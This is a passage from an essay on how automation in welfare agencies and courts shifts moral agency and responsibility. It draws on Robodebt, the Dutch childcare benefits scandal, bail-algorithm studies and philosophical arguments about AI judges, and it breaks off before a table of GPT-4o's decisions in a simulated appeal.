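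Zacka's pathologies can therefore reappear in a system's design. A low threshold and a rule that stops payment first would make a whole office behave like an enforcer. Schmitz and Bryson cite Vredenburgh's argument that AI systems most resemble the indifferent official. They add that this may be optimistic, because a system can be biased towards the interests of the company providing it.

### One threshold for a million claims

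A hypothetical benefits agency illustrates how much the scale changes. Its 1,000 caseworkers each decide 1,000 claims a year, or a million in total. The agency replaces them with software, 20 designers who build and maintain it, and 50 reviewers who hear appeals. Claimants appeal 2% of decisions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People who judge individual claims | 1,000 | 50 |
| People who design the decision software | 0 | 20 |
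| Claims that a person judges | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Claims that no person judges | 0 | 980,000 |
| Claims that one threshold affects | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the last row, "one threshold" means one caseworker's personal standard before the change and the software's threshold after it. Seventy people still make moral judgements about claims, 7% of the earlier number, and only 50 of them consider particular claimants. If the standard were made slightly stricter, so that 3% of claims that would have succeeded now fail, the change would affect 30 people if a caseworker made it and 30,000 if the designers did. Even if every appeal came from this larger group and succeeded, 10,000 people would still lose their benefit.

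Each reviewer hears 400 appeals a year, and so can spend two and a half times as long on each case as a caseworker who works the same hours. But reviewers see only people who appeal, and the claimants who most need a careful hearing may be the least able to appeal.

It is less clear whether the new system makes more mistakes. Suppose that half of the old caseworkers were strict and wrongly refused 10% of their claims, that the other half were lenient and wrongly refused none, and that together they made 50,000 wrongful refusals a year. A claimant's chances depended on which caseworker she got. If the designers are equally likely to adopt either standard, the expected number of wrongful refusals is still 50,000, but the actual number will be either 100,000 or zero. Claimants gain consistency, and the designers can fix the strict version with a single change once someone notices the problem.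 Until then, it applies to every claimant, including those who would have had a lenient caseworker.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, applied a single bad assumption on a large scale. It raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

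The unlawful part was a calculation called income averaging. Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's data often covered a whole year. The scheme divided the yearly figure by the number of fortnights. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that this method assumes people earn the same amount all year. For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stop work and claim benefits for the other half. Her total of A$13,000 averages A$500 over 26 fortnights. Although she truthfully reported no income while on benefits, averaging makes it look as though she hid A$6,500.

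A compliance officer reviewing her case would probably have found the explanation. Before Robodebt, officers manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to the extracts in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* reports that by Christmas 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. It also expected recipients to prove that they had not misstated their income. The royal commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the scheme's online phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). The commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

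The software removed moral judgement from individual cases, but officials had already failed to exercise that judgement when they designed the scheme. Services Australia, the agency now responsible for these payments, lists a manual process as the first version of the scheme after the pilot, and the unlawful debts date from July 2015, a year before the online system. The government could therefore raise unlawful debts without automation, although it could not have raised so many.

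Several people recognised the problem and raised it. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who expressed reservations in 2014, when the scheme was still a proposal, and other staff who felt silenced and left the public service. The Canberra Times reported that in January 2017 a front-line worker wrote to the head of her department that she was "being misled" about how the scheme calculated debts. The scheme continued despite tribunal decisions against income averaging, according to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. These warnings show that staff could still make moral judgements after the department had taken away their power to act on them.

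Later inquiries found fault higher up. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concluded that one official intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee in 2015, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the royal commission had referred to it. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reported that a separate taskforce found 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times. The taskforce found that the former head of the department had failed to ensure that anyone sought legal advice, and had created a culture that kept people from raising problems properly.

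The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency consult front-line staff when it designs new programmes, and that its senior executives spend time in front-line jobs. Both measures would give designers some of the knowledge that caseworkers gain from meeting claimants. Ignorance was probably not the main problem with Robodebt, though, since the people in charge had received warnings and continued the scheme.

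### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Software had a smaller part in the Dutch scandal. The tax authorities had read the childcare benefits law as "all or nothing", so parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs lost the entire benefit. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee blamed the tax authorities, the legislature for passing a law that left too little room for individual circumstances, and the administrative courts for upholding the harsh reading for years.

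People, not an algorithm, came up with this reading of the law. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, abandoned it and held that the authorities could reduce a disproportionate repayment. Parliament had not changed the law in the meantime, so on the court's new view officials had always had discretion, though they and the judges had denied it for years.

People also chose some of the families. In one case, officials suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped the benefits of roughly 300 parents who used it, without establishing what each had done. In 2017, one of the authorities' own lawyers advised that they had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her managers did not follow the advice.

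The risk model and the €3,000 threshold for presuming intent or gross negligence made things worse, and the threshold replaced a judgement that an official should have made. But without them, parents would still have lost everything over a missing receipt. Returning the decision to an official would have helped only if she had been willing to use her discretion and her superiors had let her.

### Who answers for the designers' choices

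In the invented benefits agency, automation relocates some moral agency instead of destroying it, because designers, reviewers and ministers still make moral choices. The designers have more influence over who gets a benefit than any caseworker had, and they can think about fairness in a way that a caseworker with a full waiting room cannot.

But the designers' task differs from the caseworkers'. A caseworker judges whether a particular woman had a good reason to miss her appointment, whereas a designer decides how the office should treat everyone whose file looks like hers. Anastasopoulos, in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, argues that algorithmic tools govern through statistical regularities and can therefore mishandle atypical cases. Careful design cannot fully solve this, because designers must make their choices before they know who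 will apply. It also makes no difference to the 930 people who lost their jobs that someone else now exercises more moral agency.

The claim also assumes that somebody can fairly answer for what the system does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias denied this in 2004, in the article that introduced the term "responsibility gap". He argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control and predict it. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to data, so its makers and users may be unable to predict what it will do. For example, a fraud model might learn to flag claims sent at three in the morning, and an agency might then refuse the claims of hundreds of night-shift nurses, although none of the designers intended this or knew about it.

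But they knew that the model would learn patterns nobody had thought of. They could have tested it on unusual groups or required a person to check refusals, and if they did neither, they were negligent. This reply closes most gaps of the kind Matthias had in mind, but not all, since careful people can test a system thoroughly and still miss something. Robodebt involved no such gap, because its software followed fixed rules and a person with a calculator could have reproduced its mistake.

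Schmitz and Bryson's Moral Agency Framework, a 2025 proposal for using AI in bureaucracies, starts from the premise that AI can never be held accountable. Accountability works on officials because they care about their freedom, rank and limited time, so the prospect of punishment can change what they do. A programmer can make a system respond to penalties, but an operator can remove that response just as easily. Schmitz and Bryson therefore treat AI as part of a bureaucracy's structure, like its procedures or hierarchy, which increases what the organisation can do but should have no part in choosing its goals. They use the term "ethics sink" for cases where people mistake the system for a moral agent and this hides a gap in human responsibility.

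Under the framework, the human who answers for an outcome must have both discretion and something to lose. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone who can be punished but has no discretion a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Some reviewers may already be close to this position. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) says that Australians who appeal against certain automated decisions reach a reviewer who can only order the system to assess them again. If the 50 reviewers in the invented agency had no more power than that, nobody there would judge individual claims.

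Schmitz and Bryson also respond to the worry that nobody understands how AI works, saying that officials can check a system's results without understanding its mechanism. If a tool highlights where two documents conflict, for example, someone can read both documents. They are right about many tasks, but checking results works less well when an agency acts on a prediction. If it refuses a claim because a model predicts fraud, it never finds out whether the claimant would have committed fraud. To find out, it would have to pay some claimants with high fraud scores and see what happened.

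Clear accountability would not settle Danaher's worry about how much moral judgement people exercise. The invented agency could name a person responsible for each of its million decisions, and still nobody would consider the circumstances of 980,000 claimants. The framework requires that AI not damage an agency's stability, which Schmitz and Bryson think depends on officials with varied moral outlooks. This requirement might rule out such drastic cuts, but they do not say how many officials would be enough.

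In practice people may avoid blame even where there is no gap in responsibility. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call this "agency laundering" in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). A person launders her agency when she uses a technology to do something she is responsible for, and its involvement keeps others from demanding that she account for it. The Dutch €3,000 rule could work this way. An official who wrote that a mother had deliberately cheated would have to explain how he knew, but when that label followed from the size of her debt, no official seemed to have accused her of anything. The remedy is to find out who chose the rule. Australia did much of this through a royal commission, years after the first notices, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* placed ultimate responsibility on ministers.

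Danaher's argument that some responsibility gaps are welcome is a weak defence of either scheme, because neither government had to choose between two wrongs. The Australian government could have recovered real debts by checking people's actual earnings, and the Dutch authorities could have asked parents to repay only what they owed. Setting the threshold in the invented agency comes closer to a tragic choice. Software spares the caseworkers from facing that choice a thousand times a year, but the designers still have to make it, for a million people at once.

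## Officials who approve a machine's recommendation

In courts and many agencies, a person still has to approve what the software recommends. Danaher predicts that these people will become rubber stamps. A high rate of agreement would not prove him right, because an official who judges every case carefully may still usually reach the same result as the machine. The official's ability to notice a bad recommendation and refuse to follow it matters more.

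### How an official stops judging

Suppose a model recommends stopping a man's housing benefit because it predicts that he has moved out. The official who must approve this sees a risk score of 87 out of 100 but no reasons, so she can't tell whether the score is based on an old electricity bill or something more serious. Even if the screen showed her the bill, she would need time to call him and check. With 60 files in a seven-hour day, she has seven minutes for each, and a 20-minute call would take the time of almost three. If she calls, believes him and turns out to be wrong, her manager will ask why she ignored the warning, but nobody will question her for following it. After a few hundred files in which the score was right, she may stop reading anything but the score.

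Judges who receive risk scores can often find out the reasons for them. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use in deciding whether to release someone before trial, adds up points for nine factors concerning age and criminal history. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on such tools and found that most rest on old statistical formulas. They could identify only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The evidence from courts therefore mostly concerns advice that a judge could calculate by hand, whereas Danaher was writing about patterns that no human could see. Officials might defer more to a system that relies on such patterns, or they might trust it less.

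Hurried officials take shortcuts with or without a machine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research from 1975 in which judges said they weighed many factors in setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a rule with two factors best described the bail decisions of about three quarters of the participants. A judge who used to approve whatever the prosecutor wanted and now approves whatever the algorithm recommends has not lost much moral agency.

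*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) provides better evidence that recommendations change behaviour by changing who gets the blame. Bail judges in Kentucky already had access to predictions of whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011 a new policy added a recommendation not to require money for release if the predicted risk was low or moderate. Albright compared cases on either side of the high-risk cutoff, before and after the change. The recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in cases near the cutoff. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, although the score gave judges no new information about them.

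Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows the recommendation can share the blame with its designers if the defendant commits a crime. The data fit this explanation but do not measure blame, and some judges may have been obeying the new policy. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) develop a similar idea in a theoretical model, in which a recommendation becomes a default and departing from it has a downside for the decision-maker.

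Automation bias would be a more serious problem. This is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites numerous studies that found this bias, even in experts. Some people failed to act because the system gave no warning, and others followed wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

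But officials often use their own information when they have it. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-maltreatment hotline where a glitch caused a tool to show staff some wrong risk scores. Once staff had the tool, their decisions moved closer to its assessments, but Green reports that they also overrode many of its errors.

People may also follow advice selectively. In two experiments, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They showed no general automation bias, but they tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. This pattern, called selective adherence, is a different failure from rubber-stamping, because people who accept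 only the advice that suits their prejudices are still using their judgment, though badly.

One possible remedy is to make officials decide before they see the advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which participants made predictions, then saw an algorithm's advice, and changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. Deciding first may have protected them from deference, or it may have made them stubborn. To find out, researchers would have to test whether their final answers were better than those of people who saw the advice from the start. Hiding the score altogether, as the British welfare department does, also withholds any useful information it contains.

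### Judges who see risk scores

The best test of deference comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers ran what *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes as the first real-world field experiment of its kind. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person in return for a signature or to demand cash bail. The researchers randomly selected cases in which the judge would also see the PSA's scores and a recommendation based on them. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases:

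| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge asked for a signature, algorithm recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge demanded cash bail, algorithm recommended a signature | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The three-quarters approval rate in the right-hand column overstates the judge's deference, because the judge would have agreed with most of the recommendations anyway. Seeing the advice raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect is probably between about 2 and 10 points.

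The advice had more effect when it was harsh. When the algorithm recommended cash bail, the judge required it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it. That increase matters to people who may not have the money, but the judge still rejected almost half of these recommendations even after seeing them.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the advice did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. They counted a decision as a mistake if, for example, the judge required cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge, largely because it recommended cash bail too often. A language model they tried in the judge's place also did worse, though their paper dates from 2024 and models have improved a great deal since.

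In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores to identify nonviolent offenders whom judges could safely keep out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders who scored just low enough to be recommended for diversion with those who scored just too high. Those recommended for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges were therefore paying attention to the scores, but they diverted fewer than half of the offenders for whom the tool recommended it, and they appeared to use the scores less over time.

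One would expect the opposite if judges were gradually ceasing to think. The philosopher Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, expects over-reliance to become a serious problem unless incentives change, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign of it in their review. They warn that the good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all of them American. Judges are also unusual officials, because their job is largely to reject other people's recommendations and they don't usually have a manager counting the files they finish. A benefits caseworker might find it much harder to reject a machine's recommendation.

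### When an override makes the decision worse

An official who overrides a machine uses her own judgement, but she may make more mistakes than the machine would have. Suppose a machine is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and she overrides it in 100 of them. Each override either corrects a mistake or creates one. If 40 of her overrides are correct, she corrects 40 mistakes and creates 60, so the number of correct decisions falls from 900 to 880.

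More generally, let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *r* the share of cases in which the official overrides it and *q* the share of her overrides that are correct. Her correct overrides add *rq* to the accuracy and her wrong ones subtract *r*(1 − *q*), so the final accuracy is *a* + *r*(2*q* − 1). Her overrides therefore improve accuracy only if more than half of them are correct, whatever the machine's accuracy.

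That is hard to achieve with a good machine. If the official in the example overrode the machine in 100 cases picked at random, it would have been wrong in only about ten of them, and accuracy would fall to 82%. She finds mistakes four times as often as she would by chance, but she still makes the results worse.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. They compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so that judges did not look worse merely for being lenient. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and nearly 70% did no better than random overrides would have. On average, the overrides added 2.4 percentage points to the rate at which released defendants missed court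 or were rearrested, an increase of 15%.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, which the algorithm did not use. The weaker judges gave more weight to race. They also overestimated the importance of an out-of-state address, and they detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

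These results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the judge outperformed the algorithm. This may be partly because tools differ. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a machine-learning algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7%, or incarceration by up to 41.9%, compared with the judges' own decisions. But ordinary pretrial tools are much weaker than that algorithm. A systematic review found that they scored 0.64 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An agency therefore needs to test both its software and its staff before deciding whether to encourage overrides.

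The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the official overrides only refusals of benefits, and that wrongly paying a dishonest claimant does one unit of harm while wrongly refusing an honest one does nine. Her 40 correct overrides then prevent 360 units of harm and her 60 wrong ones cause 60, so she reduces harm overall even though accuracy still falls to 88%. With these weights, she improves the outcome as long as more than a tenth of her overrides are correct.

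### When good judgement differs from good prediction

Virginia's judges often overrode high risk scores to be lenient towards young offenders. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence, on the grounds that young people are less to blame for what they do. The overrides look like mistakes if they are judged only as predictions, because young people are more likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that introducing the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

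The judges had a moral reason for departing from the score that the score did not include. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the score would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for young defendants. Which result is right depends on how much a sentence should reflect blame and how much danger, and measuring predictive accuracy cannot settle that.

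Judges also used this discretion less admirably. In the courts where the scores had the most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores. It is difficult to let judges consider a defendant's youth without also letting them act on their prejudices.

Legal rulings can raise a similar conflict. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, although it was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o ignored it and followed the precedent, as students in the earlier experiment had done. The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), found that other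 leading models also tended to follow the law. A judge who signed such a model's drafts might therefore apply the law more accurately than one who wrote her own, but she might also fail to notice when the precedent was unjust.

This suggests treating different parts of a decision differently. Whether the man on housing benefit has moved out is a question of fact, and he has a much stronger interest in a correct answer than in the official's chance to exercise moral agency. If the software is reliable, the office could reasonably tell her to override it only when she has new evidence, such as a phone call to the landlord. But a prediction of a 19-year-old's future crimes doesn't show how much blame he deserves for a burglary, so deferring to it doesn't help a judge assess his blame more accurately.

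### Blame without control

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies rely on, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look safer than they are.

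This criticism does not support Danaher's prediction. Some of Green's evidence concerns people who trust machines too much, such as the London police, but the evidence about American judges is that they often override recommendations to release defendants, and so detain more people. These judges are poor safeguards because they use their own judgement badly, not because they rubber-stamp what the machine recommends.

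Green also argues that oversight policies let vendors and agencies push responsibility onto front-line workers. Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS risk score, acknowledged that its algorithm could make mistakes and wrote that staff should "override the computed risk as appropriate". Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, claimed that its child-welfare tool would have few, if any, unintended bad effects because workers were willing to use their discretion. Such statements make workers responsible for catching the software's errors without showing that they have the time or information to do so.

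The official with seven minutes for each file could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system she barely controls and so protects the organisation that runs it. If the man had not moved out and lost his home because his benefit stopped, the agency could truthfully say that an employee approved the decision. Perhaps she would deserve some of the blame, if she could have asked for more information and didn't bother. But her managers made the mistake likely by giving her 60 files a day and a score without reasons, and they might never have to explain themselves.

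This idea is in some tension with Albright's, since it describes people who take the blame for a machine, while Albright describes judges who use one to avoid blame. Both can happen, and rank probably makes a difference. A judge can point to a recommendation that official policy endorsed, but a junior caseworker may be blamed for following one because it came with a reminder to use her professional judgement.

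An official who approves a machine's recommendation may not feel that the decision was hers. Green cites research from 2006 and 2012 suggesting that automation can reduce operators' sense of control, responsibility and moral agency. This is worrying because officials who feel less responsible may take less care. But an official who could have checked the file is still responsible for not checking it, whatever she felt when she approved the recommendation.

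### Whether advice frees officials for moral judgement

The opposing view is that machines can give officials better information and more time for the moral part of a decision. For example, a caseworker who doesn't have to calculate a claimant's income can spend longer considering whether the claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. Danaher rejects a version of this view.

The largest experiment with a language model in courts partly supports this view. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an AI assistant built around Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course. In a district with a typical share of judges given both JudgeGPT and training in its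 use, courts resolved 1,848 more cases a year (6.3%), and appeals fell slightly.

Judges used JudgeGPT mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. The training moved them towards tasks such as summarising and improving text, and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check. A judge who asks an assistant to tidy up her reasoning has still done the reasoning herself, which is very different from approving a machine's verdict.

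But the experiment measured output, so it cannot show whether judges gave more thought to the moral side of their cases. Judges did not report a heavier workload. If they worked the same hours, the average time per resolved case fell by about 6%. The assistant may have saved more drafting time than that, leaving judges longer to think about the merits, or they may have thought less and finished sooner. Green cites older research which found that automating part of a task can make the rest harder, so saving time on drafting won't necessarily improve judges' judgement.

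Faster decisions have moral value of their own in Pakistan, which had about 2.26 million pending cases in 2024 and has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. A widow waiting for a ruling on her land might gladly accept a judge spending slightly less time on her case if the ruling came a year earlier.

A machine's advice may also make officials less afraid to be lenient. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. The state introduced risk scores for sex offenders only to authorise longer sentences for those rated dangerous, yet incarceration and average sentence length for sex offenders fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores may have let judges be lenient by protecting them from political attack. If so, the scores helped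 some judges act on their own moral judgement, though they would not protect a judge who wanted to be lenient to someone with a high score.

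## What is lost when no person judges the case

In Virginia, Kentucky and Pakistan, a human judge still decided every case, but a court could let software decide instead. Imagine two courts that each sentence a burglar. In the first, a judge reads the file, listens to the burglar and sends him to prison for 14 months. In the second, an AI system reads the same file and a transcript of what he said, and orders the same 14 months for equally good reasons. Suppose the system always gives the verdict and sentence that a good human judge would have given.

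The second court's results are as good as the first's, so complaints that AI judges are biased or invent cases don't apply to it. If the second burglar has still lost something, better technology will not restore it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) thought that human judges needed a defence that didn't rest on better results. They expected the usual defence, that people catch disastrous errors which machines miss, to weaken as machines improved.

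### Susienka's argument about the person judged

Susienka thinks the second burglar has lost something. Her argument in *Bearing the Moral Weight* has four steps:

1. A judge has duties of justice and respect towards the particular defendants in her court.
2. To fulfil these duties, she must show them recognition respect.
3. In a decision as serious as a prison sentence, this requires someone to bear the moral weight of the decision.
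4. An AI system cannot bear it.

If all four are true, a court that lets AI decide fails the burglar even when the sentence is right.

The duties in the first step come from the judge's role. Someone reading about the burglary in a newspaper need not think about what the burglar deserves, but the judge must, just as a doctor must think about her own patients. Susienka therefore separates courts and hospitals from self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, where a person often has no time to take over.

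"Recognition respect" is the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the regard owed to people simply because they are persons. He contrasted it with appraisal respect, which is esteem for someone's character or achievements. The burglar is owed recognition respect as much as anyone else, even if he has no claim to esteem.

Susienka thinks that to bear the moral weight of a sentence, a person has to make the judgement her own, knowing what it will do to the defendant's life. An official who merely reads out the AI's decision does not do this. Susienka also thinks the decision should affect the person who makes it, and that we should worry about a judge who was unmoved by such decisions.

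This differs from a responsibility gap, which opens when a system causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Susienka's complaint applies even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the second court appointed an official who promised to resign and pay compensation for any wrongful sentence. That would close the responsibility gap. But the burglar received the right sentence, so the official would have nothing to answer for, and there would still be no person who had considered his case.

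Susienka argues that it is not enough for an AI judge to treat all defendants alike, because no other person would have recognised them as human beings of equal worth.

Her weaker supporting point is that AI judges people by data about others, such as those who share their postcode, and that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. This criticism applies better to risk scores than to a language model that reads the burglar's own file. The claim about probability is also too strong, since a patient can reasonably want to know how many people survive an operation. But her four steps don't depend on this point.

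The third step is the most disputable. One could argue that a court shows respect through its procedure, by telling the burglar what he is accused of, letting him speak and answering his arguments, and the second court does all of this. Susienka can reply that the system's reasons do not express anyone's regard for the burglar, much as a condolence letter means less if a machine wrote and sent it. That seems right, but a criminal sentence also has to be fair and protect the public, whereas a condolence letter only has to express regard. Susienka has identified a real loss without showing how much it matters compared with those other aims. She accepts that handing a decision to AI may sometimes be the best option overall.

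She also argues that delegating such decisions harms the people who would have made them, but that is a separate question from what the burglar loses.

### A judge who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that automated courts lose "role-reversibility", the principle that in a democracy, people who make decisions about others should be subject to the same kind of decision themselves. A judge who sentences a burglar could in principle stand trial herself, and knowing this may lead her to think "there but for the grace of God go I". When such a person judges, citizens are in a sense ruling themselves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants. The clearest example of role-reversibility is a criminal jury, whose members come from the same public as the defendant.

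A bored judge who never looks up from her papers could satisfy this condition, although she would fail Susienka's. The condition also fits some human courts poorly. A judge who holds only her own country's citizenship will not face deportation from it, but few people conclude that this disqualifies her from deciding deportation cases. Perhaps it is enough that she is subject to the legal system as a whole. Role-reversibility is then easier to satisfy, but less likely to lead her to imagine herself in the place of the man in front of her.

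Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) objects in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. One such end is presumably restraint, since people who might face a harsh court have a reason to oppose harshness. Legislators and voters would still have that reason if software applied the laws. This is a good reply if role-reversibility is only a safeguard, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks being judged by an equal is valuable in itself.

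In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), the philosopher John Tasioulas, whom Susienka cites in support of a right to a human decision, argues more broadly that discussions of AI judges focus on outputs, such as whether decisions conform to the law, and neglect the process. A good process must be explainable, someone must answer for it, and those who judge must have a reciprocal relationship with those they judge. An AI system might provide explanations, but it is harder to see how it could answer for a decision or have such a relationship with a defendant. Tasioulas concludes that replacing a judge with AI has drawbacks that a count of correct decisions leaves out, though not that it should never be done.

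### What Huq and Coglianese would guarantee instead

Some judges defend human courts by appealing to public confidence. In June 2026 Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, wrote that people will accept an adverse decision less readily if it seems to come from a machine (Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*). Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, mentions supporting research, which found that people regard human judges as fairer than AI judges. But public opinion can change, and people who grow up with AI may feel differently. Susienka's argument would still apply even if the public happily accepted AI judges.

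The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that there is a general right to a human decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* explains that he found each possible justification inadequate: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the worry that machines do not reason properly about individuals, and harm to third parties. Huq accepts limits on automation, but according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, he bases them on technical and practical grounds and finds no intrinsic moral objection to automated government. He would give people a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, with protection for privacy and due process.

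Huq is also sceptical about letting people appeal to a human. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines a system that grades students. If the people who appeal are mostly wealthy parents whose children deserved their low grades, and the human reviewers give in to some of them, appeals will make the grades less accurate overall. He would rather have someone review how the whole system performs.

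None of the justifications Huq examined is quite the same as recognition respect, so Susienka can accept much of what he says. They disagree about what to do if machines become more accurate than people. Suppose that, out of 1,000 innocent defendants, human judges would convict 30 and an AI system would convict 10. Keeping the human judges would give all 1,000 the recognition Susienka describes, but 20 more of them would be wrongly convicted. That would be hard to justify to those 20. Susienka doesn't have to justify it, because her argument shows only that something is missing when human and machine results are equal.

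In The Regulatory Review's *Building Empathy Into an Automated State*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese tries to keep both the accuracy of automated decisions and human contact. He points out that a right to a human decision would not guarantee empathy, because officials can be cold, and that it would preserve their errors and biases. He proposes a right to human empathy instead. Software could decide a disability claim from medical records, but the agency would have to give the claimant a chance to speak to a person who listened and acknowledged her situation.

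Coglianese's proposal would change how American courts think about procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that certain welfare recipients must have an oral hearing before the government ends their benefits. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) made the required procedure depend largely on how much it would reduce errors and what it would cost. Coglianese thinks an accurate AI system would easily pass that test, so the test leaves out part of what a hearing is for.

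A hearing with no effect on the decision could be worse than none. If an official listened for an hour to a woman who had lost her disability benefit, agreed that she couldn't work, and then explained that he had no power to change anything, she might reasonably feel insulted. The proposal is more attractive if he can add to the evidence. Her medical records may not show that she can walk to the shop on Monday but can't leave her bed on Tuesday. If he recorded this and the system reassessed her claim, he would have affected the result without making the decision. Susienka could still object that nobody had endorsed the decision, but the woman would have much of what she wanted from a hearing.

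### AI and human judges on the same cases

All of this assumes that an AI judge could match a good human one. Posner and Saran tested this in their "Judge AI" experiment, first posted in January 2025. They used a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges and 91 law students had already decided in research by Spamann and Klöhn. The case was based on the trial of a Yugoslav general whose support had helped another army attack civilians. The legal question was whether he could be guilty without having specifically directed his support towards the crimes.

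Each version combined a precedent for upholding or reversing the conviction with one of two defendants. The sympathetic one regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while the unsympathetic one mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The table gives the share of decisions that upheld the conviction, worked out from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report:

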